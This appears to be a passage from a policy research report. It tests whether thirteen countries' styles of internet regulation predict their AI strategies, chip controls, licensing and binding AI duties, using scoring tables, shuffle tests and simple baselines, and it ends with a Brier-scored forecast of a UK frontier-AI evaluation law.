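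The United States and Japan are both labelled internationalist, but their compute controls reflect what each country sells more than a shared attachment to open networks. American companies design most advanced AI chips, and Washington has set its own restrictions on their sale. Japan buys those chips, so it could not restrict their sale. It did restrict chipmaking equipment, where its own companies are strong, but in line with its allies.

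A country's position in the AI supply chain explains less about its rules for models. Malaysia and Vietnam both import advanced chips and host no frontier developer, but Vietnam has a general AI law in force, while Malaysia is still only planning a bill.

CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a think-tank paper from a project that Amazon and Microsoft supported, suggests why Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore might avoid binding law. They have little hold over foreign developers, and strict rules could put their own smaller companies at a further disadvantage. But South Korea avoided the second problem by setting the threshold in its law high enough to spare most of its own companies.

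### American and Chinese pressure

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have different internet labels, gateway and culturist, but both accepted American security and reporting conditions in return for chips. The gateway label correctly predicted this for the Emirates. Saudi Arabia accepted the conditions despite its different label, so American control of the chips is the simpler explanation for both.

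Singapore and Malaysia faced similar American pressure over chip smuggling, but Malaysia introduced a chip permit while Singapore relied on fraud law. That pressure explains why both governments acted, but not why they chose different legal tools.

There is no comparable case of Chinese pressure among the other twelve countries. Even Vietnam, which borders China and has the same kind of one-party government, took much of its AI law from Europe. China may have less to withhold, since its developers release many of their models publicly and a government can't easily attach conditions to a model that anyone can already download.

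### Regime type

Perhaps democracies and autocracies govern AI differently, regardless of how they regulate the internet. In 2014, Kerr tested a version of this idea for internet regulation by comparing how much online content 73 countries blocked with their Freedom House civil liberties ratings. Blocking was scored on a scale up to four, and the civil liberties ratings ran from one (freest) to seven (most repressive).

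Repressive states did filter more. Each step towards repression went with about 0.37 points more filtering, so the predicted difference between the freest and the most repressive states was about 2.2 points. But regime type accounted for only about 30 per cent of the variation between countries. Heavy filtering occurred mostly in repressive states, though many of them filtered little. South Korea and India, both democracies, filtered more than Russia at the time.

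Kerr also found that the link between internet use and filtering differed by type of regime. A ten-point rise in the percentage of people online was associated with about 0.28 points more filtering in countries that Freedom House rated "not free" and about 0.16 points less in those it rated "free". The 23 "partly free" countries showed no clear trend. These figures cover only blocking and filtering, so they miss states that controlled the internet through arrests, surveillance or informal requests to companies.

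Regime type is a poor guide to whether a country has a general AI law. South Korea, a democracy, and Vietnam, a one-party state, both have one, and the two laws took effect within six weeks of each other. China and Vietnam have similar political systems, but only China makes companies wait for officials to accept a filing before they launch a public chatbot.

The type of regime is a better guide to the rules' purpose. China tests chatbots on forbidden political questions, and no democracy among the thirteen does. In a study of national AI plans, the Stimson Center found that the countries trying to build systems of accountability were generally democracies, while other countries' plans barely mentioned the subject.

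### Income and research capacity

There is still little statistical work on what predicts AI regulation. In *Destined for Balance?*, Sun and Chen (2025) asked why some states concentrate AI governance in central government while others leave more to local governments and companies. They scored the United States, China, Germany, France, Singapore, India, Brazil and Russia on several conditions and looked for combinations that go with a given outcome.

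In a study of eight countries, rich states with strong AI research tended to decentralise AI governance, while those with weaker research tended to centralise it. Income and research capacity mattered more than the level of ethical risk. These results are plausible, but the three conditions can combine in eight ways, so the study had an average of one country per combination. The measure of decentralisation also included the number of open AI models and datasets a country had produced. A country with strong research will probably have more of these however it governs them, so part of the result may come from how decentralisation was measured. The study did not include regime type as a condition.

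Income does not look like a strong predictor of internet law either. *Lawful but Awful* (2025), a study of legislation on online misinformation, compared each country's income per person with the year it passed its first such law since 1995. Poorer countries tended to legislate earlier, but the relationship was weak.

### Changes of government

The United States is the clearest test of how a change of government affects AI policy, because its internet record, political system and place in the supply chain barely changed when Donald Trump returned to office. His administration soon dropped both the requirement that developers report their safety tests and the worldwide chip-licensing rule. A 2014 label for the country's style of internet regulation could not have predicted either decision.

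The change of president mattered less for chip sales to China. Both administrations restricted them, although Trump's later approved more.

A new government does not always bring a new policy. Britain's Labour government has not passed the binding rules it promised, and South Korea's AI law took effect on schedule under a president elected after parliament had passed it. Whether policy changes depends partly on its legal form. An American president can revoke an executive order without Congress, but changing a statute takes a vote in the legislature. CERRE points out that Congress has passed no major AI law, so federal policy has changed with each administration. China has had the same leader throughout, and CERRE finds its AI priorities fairly constant since 2017.

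Party also matters within the United States. Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state level AI bills* reports that states that proposed AI laws tended to be younger, richer and more Democratic. But wealth and party overlap, and Republican Texas passed a law in 2025 barring developers from building AI systems that encourage self-harm or crime.

### Imitation and the Brussels effect

Governments may also write similar rules because they copy each other. The best-known theory of how this happens comes from Anu Bradford's 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*, which argues that the European Union can set rules for the world without asking anyone else to agree. The argument has several steps:

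1. The EU adopts strict rules and has the staff and legal powers to enforce them.
2. Its market is too large for most global companies to abandon, and they can't avoid the rules by moving, because the rules protect customers who live in Europe.
3. Companies find it cheaper to make one product that meets the European standard than to make several, so they apply the standard everywhere.
4. Having paid to comply, they have less reason to oppose similar laws elsewhere, and may even want their local competitors to face them.

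Data protection is the usual example. According to CERRE, the EU hoped to repeat that success with the AI Act, through technical standards for high-risk systems and duties on general-purpose models.

Sceptics reply that the third step fails for AI, because companies can divide compliance by market. A developer can label images only for European users, or switch off a feature only in Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU and Apple delayed its AI features there. Both showed that they could treat Europe separately, though neither was responding mainly to the AI Act. A company can also leave a market altogether. According to ProMarket, Google and Meta pulled out of China rather than follow its censorship laws.

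The contrast with data protection is weaker than this reply suggests, because companies could also limit their compliance with data protection law to certain regions, and some did. When Europe's law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe no longer had contracts with its Irish subsidiary, which meant the law didn't cover them.

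For AI, the Brussels effect is more plausible for the safety testing of frontier models than for rules on labels or high-risk uses. A developer usually trains one frontier model for the whole world, so if European law makes it test that model for loss of control, Americans will use the tested model too. Training a second model to avoid the tests would cost far more than running them. Rules on the services built on a model, such as a ban on a particular use, are much easier to confine to Europe.

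Separating users can also be harder than it looks. Anthropic, for example, could not exclude foreigners from two of its models without also excluding others. But sorting users by location is easier than sorting them by nationality, so a developer may still be able to treat Europe separately.

Legislatures have also copied parts of European law. Vietnam and Chile borrowed from the AI Act, and GIGA, a German research institute, describes South Africa's policy framework as similar to the EU's, even though South Africa belongs to the BRICS group with China and Russia. CERRE notes that California's definitions of foundation and frontier models parallel the European ones. Colorado also followed the European example when it passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024, but it removed the law's duties on risk management and impact assessment in May 2026, before they took effect.

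France and Vietnam are both labelled culturist in their internet regulation, and both have AI rules with a European structure. France has these rules because it belongs to the EU, and Vietnam chose to borrow the structure, so their shared internet style does not explain the resemblance. A country's additions to a borrowed law, such as Vietnam's clauses on national culture, are better evidence of its aims than the parts it copied.

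Smaller powers can also influence other countries' policies. Arab News' *AI’s shadow global governance*, an opinion article by a researcher who maps links between national AI strategies, points out that many developing countries are copying India's digital identity and payments system. Governments may also adopt similar policies without copying each other. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, warn that governments can respond independently to the same event, so a researcher has to establish which government acted first and whether the later one knew about it.

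### Do national AI strategies fall into blocs?

In *How countries write their AI futures* (LSE Business Review, May 2026), Antoine and Chalmers compared the text of 56 countries' latest national AI strategies. They scored each on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They did not rely on keywords, so two strategies could score similarly even if they used different words.

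From these scores Antoine and Chalmers calculated how much each text emphasised ethics and regulation relative to growth and innovation, and how much it emphasised practical delivery, such as public services and data infrastructure. They then grouped countries by their scores on all eight themes and found four clusters, none of which matched an American, European or Chinese bloc. The United States was in a cluster with Britain and Australia, but also with Bangladesh and Ethiopia. EU members were divided between clusters, and China's cluster included Estonia, India and Japan.

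Antoine and Chalmers name twelve of the thirteen countries examined here, all except Vietnam. The table adds each country's internet style.

| Cluster | Countries and their internet styles |
|---|---|
| Growth-oriented, with emphasis on climate and data | United States and United Kingdom (internationalist), Brazil (developmentalist) |
| Balanced, with emphasis on ethics and regulation | France and Saudi Arabia (culturist), Malaysia (developmentalist), South Korea (neo-mercantilist) |
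| Balanced, with emphasis on the economy and public services | China (neo-mercantilist), India (developmentalist), Japan (internationalist), Singapore (gateway) |
| Light coverage of all eight themes | United Arab Emirates (gateway) |

These twelve countries form 66 pairs. Of the nine pairs with the same internet style, two (22 per cent) are in the same cluster. Of the 57 pairs with different styles, 13 (23 per cent) are in the same cluster. By this report's calculation, then, knowing that two countries shared an internet style would not have helped to predict whether their AI strategies had similar themes.

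That result is only weak evidence against the styles as predictors, because the eight themes do not correspond to the five aims. No theme separates building national companies from attracting foreign ones, so a gateway strategy and a neo-mercantilist one could both score highly on growth. The themes also don't cover national culture or shared international standards.

Clustering will sort almost any set of documents into groups, and the groups depend on the themes and texts the researchers choose. Antoine and Chalmers acknowledge that they based the United States' position on the 2025 AI Action Plan, and that a shorter set of proposals from March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere. Strategies are also a poor guide to spending. The Emirates' strategy covers each theme only lightly, yet the country is building one of the world's largest AI data-centre projects.

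Other studies have found different groups. Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* rated 34 countries as high, medium or low on six attributes and found only three pairs with identical profiles: Belgium and the United Kingdom, France and Serbia, and Sweden and the Emirates. Antoine and Chalmers also put Belgium with the United Kingdom but separate Sweden from the Emirates. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) studied no more than twenty strategies and did find patterns that differed by governance model.

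Some goals are too common to distinguish countries. Of the 74 national strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded, 71 support AI research and 68 support ethical AI. The strategies differ more on human rights and public participation, and Faveri and Bhasin warn that governments may adopt ethical language without acting on it. Textual studies like this one can refute the claim that every country follows one of three models, but they cannot show why a government chose its priorities or whether it will fund them.

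### Were the internet styles ever stable?

Some countries changed how they regulated the internet before the 2014 cut-off, and others soon afterwards. Russia, which is not one of the thirteen, had long left most online political discussion alone. After mass protests in 2011 and 2012, it created a national list of banned websites. Kerr reports that officials used it to ban more than 180 sites in its first two weeks, including a humour site that mocked Vladimir Putin. A description of Russia's style from 2010 would have been out of date by the end of 2012.

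In *Asian States Must Rethink Their Approach to Digital Governance*, a Chatham House opinion piece, Shastry (2020) describes a similar change across Asia. Shastry recalls that the region's leaders praised an open internet around 2010, but says that a decade later many of their governments were copying Chinese methods of control. Shastry counts Vietnam among the close imitators and Singapore, India and Malaysia among the milder ones. The account fits Malaysia best, because its government had promised not to censor the internet and now licenses large social media services. It fits Vietnam and Singapore less well, because both were already controlling online content in the 1990s.

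Europe's style changed twice, so an observer would have described it differently in 1995, 2005 and 2020. Around 2000, Europe moved from public utilities to competition, which brought it closer to the American approach. An EU directive in 2000 protected hosting companies from liability for illegal material they did not know about, much as American law did. The EU later became stricter than the United States, with its data protection law of 2016 and its Digital Services Act of 2022.

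Many governments also changed their rules on data. Ortiz Freuler reports a decline in open data flows, which means that more than 80 of the 143 countries sampled changed their approach between 2000 and 2022. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counts 77 measures requiring local data storage or processing in East Asia and the Pacific by 2024, 66 in Europe and Central Asia, and only three in North America. These totals exaggerate the difference between governments because North America has far fewer countries, but they show how common such rules have become in regions that once had few.

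If styles drift, more recent digital policy might predict AI policy better. A fair test would use evidence from 2015 to 2021, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed the debate. That evidence would have improved forecasts for the United States, which blacklisted Huawei in 2019, and for Saudi Arabia, whose Vision 2030 plan made foreign investment a priority. But it would have misled forecasters about Britain, which proposed strict duties for online platforms in 2019 but has not passed a law on frontier AI, and about India, which tightened its platform rules in 2021 and then chose voluntary guidelines for AI developers.

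Later evidence is also less independent of the AI policy it is supposed to predict. By the end of 2020, 49 countries had a national AI strategy, according to Faveri and Bhasin, so a forecaster using digital policy from those years would partly be using AI policy to predict AI policy. Digital policy and AI policy can also share a cause. Rivalry with China, for example, lay behind both the American blacklisting of Huawei and the chip controls that followed three years later, so the blacklisting would have been a good warning of the controls even if it did nothing to cause them.

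## How well do the old styles forecast AI policy?

The five internet styles scored 23.5 out of 39 points, or 60 per cent, as predictors of AI policy in the thirteen countries. On most questions, a forecaster who knew nothing about a country's internet record could have done as well or better. The exception is whether a country has binding AI rules that apply across its economy, which the styles predicted well, but nobody had set that question in advance.

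### The full tally

The scores below are this report's own judgements, with one point for a hit and half a point for a half-hit.

| Country | Internet style | Strategy | Compute | Licensing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Gateway | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | Gateway | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| France | Culturist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Vietnam | Culturist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
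| Saudi Arabia | Culturist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| India | Developmentalist | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Malaysia | Developmentalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Brazil | Developmentalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| China | Neo-mercantilist | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| South Korea | Neo-mercantilist | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| United States | Internationalist | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| United Kingdom | Internationalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
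| Japan | Internationalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| **All thirteen** | | **6.5 (50%)** | **8 (62%)** | **9 (69%)** | **23.5 (60%)** |

The styles did worst on strategy, the outcome that best separates them, and best on licensing, the easiest to guess.

| Style | Hits | Half-hits | Misses | Points | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 of 6 | 75% |
| Culturist | 1 | 7 | 1 | 4.5 of 9 | 50% |
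| Developmentalist | 2 | 7 | 0 | 5.5 of 9 | 61% |
| Neo-mercantilist | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 of 6 | 75% |
| Internationalist | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4.5 of 9 | 50% |

The two styles with the highest rates cover only two countries each, and China alone supplies three of the four neo-mercantilist hits.

More than half of the 39 scores are half-hits, so the 60 per cent success rate depends heavily on how much credit a partly correct prediction receives. The rate would be 33 per cent if half-hits received no credit and 87 per cent if they received full credit.

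### Can simpler rules do as well?

The record of expert political prediction is a good reason to try simple rules first. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the experts found it hard to outperform even simple statistical models. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues add that policy changes were among the subjects on which experts had trouble beating the base rate (how often something happens in general). They also note that the study did not show, as is popularly claimed, that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Collins's review of Tetlock's book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes that observers who know the base rates should simply predict the most common outcome.

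That is the first baseline. The second uses only whether a country hosts a frontier AI developer, as a simple measure of its position in the AI supply chain. By the test that Schwab and colleagues use, only two of the thirteen countries do, the United States and China.

The third baseline uses only whether a country signed the telecommunications treaty of December 2012. The ITU lists 89 signatories, including Brazil, China, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, but not France, India, Japan, the United Kingdom or the United States. The three internationalist states, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, did not sign, as their label suggests. But neither did culturist France or developmentalist India, and signing does not distinguish the other styles from each other.

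To compare the rules, the table replaces the points with four simple questions for which every rule predicts an answer. It shows how many of the thirteen countries each rule predicts correctly. The supply-chain and treaty rules predict the most common answer within each group of countries.

| Question | Internet style | Most common answer | Supply chain | 2012 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which aim, if any, clearly comes first in the AI strategy? | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
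| Does the country restrict trade in AI chips on its own terms? | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Must a general AI service get official clearance before launch? | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Do binding, economy-wide duties apply to companies that build or provide AI? | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The baselines have an unfair advantage because they use answers that nobody had in 2014. Tetlock and colleagues make the same point about the base rates in their study. Even so, the treaty never predicts better than the most common answer, so it adds no predictive value.

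In nine countries no single aim clearly comes first. China and South Korea put national firms first, and Singapore and the United Kingdom put growth and wider use first, judging by their spending. A forecast of "a mixture" is right for the nine countries, but it is vague. Forecasts based on the old styles are riskier because they name one aim, and they counted as half-hits when that aim was part of the mixture.

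The supply-chain rule wrongly predicts chip policy only for Malaysia, because of its chip permit. The styles imply that only neo-mercantilist states would restrict the chip trade, so they are wrong about Malaysia, South Korea and, most importantly, the United States.

On the fourth question, the styles are more accurate than giving every country the most common answer. The culturist and neo-mercantilist styles imply binding rules, while the other three imply voluntary rules or delay. Binding economy-wide duties apply in China, France, South Korea and Vietnam, so the only error is Saudi Arabia, which has none. France is a doubtful success because its duties come from the EU and its government tried to weaken them. If France is counted as having no such law of its own, the styles are right for eleven countries and the most common answer is right for ten.

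### Why "no licence" is an easy prediction

In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, reports that 96.6 per cent of his 2,803 forecasts were correct. A critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 per cent of the time, because there were only 51 tornadoes. But that rule would have missed all 51, including the 28 that Finley forecast correctly.

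Licensing is similarly rare. Of the thirteen countries, only China requires official approval before companies launch a general AI service. Predicting "no licence" everywhere is therefore right for twelve countries. Predictions based on the old styles are also right for twelve. Like Finley's forecasts, they identify the rare case but include a false alarm, correctly predicting licensing in China and wrongly predicting it in South Korea.

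That is only weak evidence. If the labels were assigned at random, China would still be one of the two neo-mercantilist states 2 times in 13, or 15 per cent of the time. The evidence from the other styles is weaker. The eight gateway, developmentalist and internationalist states all lack a licence, as predicted, but that would happen by chance 5 times in 13, or 38 per cent of the time.

The points system has the same problem. A forecaster who ignored the labels and gave every country the gateway prediction of no licence and no registration duty would earn 10 points out of 12. The five styles earned 8.5 on the same twelve countries. Both scores leave out Saudi Arabia, where nobody has confirmed the absence of such a duty. Under the strict definition of model licensing, which excludes China's system, none of the thirteen countries is known to license models, so the question can't test the styles.

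### Shuffling the labels

A shuffle test asks how often meaningless labels would do as well as the real ones. Imagine thirteen cards, two marked "gateway", three "culturist", three "developmentalist", two "neo-mercantilist" and three "internationalist". Someone shuffles them and deals one to each country. There are 7,207,200 distinct ways to do this:

13! ÷ (2! × 3! × 3! × 2! × 3!) = 7,207,200

The next step is to count how many of these arrangements match AI policy at least as well as the real labels do.

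The strategy test uses the four countries with a clear first aim. The real labels match two of them, China and South Korea. At least two match in 1,191,120 arrangements of the labels, or 16.5 per cent, so chance would do as well about one time in six. This is weak evidence for the styles.

The result also depends on how one interprets a few budgets. If the United Kingdom is classed as having no clear first aim, the figure falls to 8 per cent. If the United Kingdom's classification is unchanged and the United States is classed as putting national firms first, the figure rises to 23 per cent.

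The labels are better at predicting binding duties. All four countries that have them are among the five labelled culturist or neo-mercantilist. If the labels were assigned at random, this would happen only 0.7 per cent of the time, or 3.5 per cent if France is not counted as having binding duties. This is the best statistical evidence that the styles predict AI policy. But labels tested against enough questions will eventually fit one by chance, so this result needs to be tested on countries outside the thirteen.

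A shuffle test on the full 23.5 points would require every country's score under all five labels, or 195 scores, but the country comparisons supply only 72. The real labels would probably score higher than random ones, but hindsight could explain some of the difference.

### Rescoring with the second-best labels

The second-best labels are a tougher comparison than random ones, because each was a plausible alternative. On the 33 outcomes with enough evidence to score, they received 14 points (42 per cent), compared with 18.5 (56 per cent) for the first labels.

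The first label predicted AI policy better in Singapore, Vietnam, India, Brazil, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Japan. The second did better in France, Malaysia and the United States, and the two tied in the other three countries. France and the United States both scored higher under the neo-mercantilist label, which fits the suspicion that many governments now want national AI companies. But that label earned only 7.5 out of 18 points across the six countries where it was the second label, so it is not a better guide in general.

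Chance could also explain this gap. If a coin toss had decided which label came first in each of the ten countries without a tie, the first labels would lead by at least 4.5 points in 94 of the 1,024 possible results, or 9 per cent.

### A forecast for the United Kingdom

The styles would be useful for AI safety if they improved forecasts about particular laws. For example, will a British law in force by the end of 2028 require developers of the most capable AI models to evaluate them for dangerous abilities before release? A voluntary agreement would not count, nor would a law that merely let the government test models itself.

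The first step in making a forecast is to find a reference class, a set of comparable cases that provides a base rate. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) studied volunteers who forecast 199 world events over two years. Some volunteers received about 45 minutes of training in probability, which included reference classes and base rates, and they were more accurate than untrained forecasters in both years.

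The twenty jurisdictions surveyed by Schwab and colleagues are a reasonable basis for estimating how often lawmakers adopt a binding evaluation duty. France and Germany take theirs from the EU, which leaves eighteen separate lawmakers. Schwab and colleagues write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, but their detailed count includes Article 30 of South Korea's AI act. If we count South Korea, two of the eighteen adopted a duty in the 44 months between ChatGPT's release and the end of the survey. At that rate, a lawmaker that still lacks a duty, such as the United Kingdom, has about a 6.5 per cent chance of adopting one in the 25 months to the end of 2028. Without South Korea, the chance is about 3 per cent. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted similar duties, but none of their bills has passed.

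The United Kingdom's internationalist style of internet regulation suggests that it will prefer shared standards to a law of its own, and none of the three internationalist states has binding national duties of this kind. Three countries are too few to justify a large adjustment, so the forecast multiplies the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not) by 0.8. This lowers the probability from 6.5 per cent, or odds of about 1 to 14, to about 5 per cent.

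**Supply chain.** The United Kingdom hosts no frontier developer, but neither do the other lawmakers in the reference class. The base rate already includes most of this handicap, so a large adjustment would count it twice. A smaller adjustment is fair because British ministers cite dependence on foreign AI systems as a reason not to legislate. In December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected mandatory outside testing before release and warned that extra rules could make American systems harder to obtain, according to *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (EconoTimes, 2026). He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). Multiplying the odds by 0.75 brings the probability to 4 per cent.

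Other evidence suggests that Britain may pass a law. In November 2026 a committee of MPs found ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules, including the lack of any requirement for safety evidence before release. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), recommends legislation, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed adding a clause to a cyber security bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. The proposal shows that some ministers are willing to regulate foreign firms, but the clause would let officials test platforms without placing a duty on developers. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to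 agree on how far the rules should go.

These developments justify a larger adjustment than the style or the supply chain does. The forecast multiplies the odds by three.

| Step | Odds multiplied by | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | – | 6.5% |
| Internationalist style | 0.8 | 5% |
| Supply-chain position | 0.75 | 4% |
| Recent events in Britain | 3 | 11% |

The final forecast is 11 per cent. The three multipliers are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably arrive at 5 or 20 per cent. Without the label for Britain's style of internet regulation, the same steps give 13 per cent. The label therefore lowers the forecast by two percentage points, much less than a few weeks of British political news would change it.

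### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. On this scale, 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. (Mellers and colleagues use an older version that runs to 2, so their scores are not comparable.)

- If Britain has no such law by the end of 2028, the forecast scores (0.11 − 0)² = 0.012.
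- If it has one, the forecast scores (0.11 − 1)² = 0.79.

A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Forecasters have a reason to be honest, because they get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

One forecast is little evidence of skill, since an event with an 11 per cent chance will sometimes happen. Averages over many questions are more useful. If a forecaster gives 11 per cent on ten questions and one of the events occurs, the average score is 0.09. Someone who had said 0 per cent every time would score 0.10, which is almost as good. A forecaster can therefore look accurate on rare events by ruling them out, as with Finley's tornadoes.

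A forecaster could also use the Brier score to test the internet styles directly, by making two predictions for each country, one with the label and one without, and comparing the average scores once the results were in. In the British case, the label would improve the score from 0.017 to 0.012 if no law passes and worsen it from 0.76 to 0.79 if one does. Because these differences are so small, the test would need many countries and several kinds of law.

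It is hard to know beforehand whether specialist knowledge will improve a forecast. Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would change. On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for non-specialists (lower scores are better). On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance. The samples were small, with four nuclear specialists in the first group and eleven in the second. Nobody has yet run a comparable test of whether knowing a country's internet policy improves forecasts of its AI laws.
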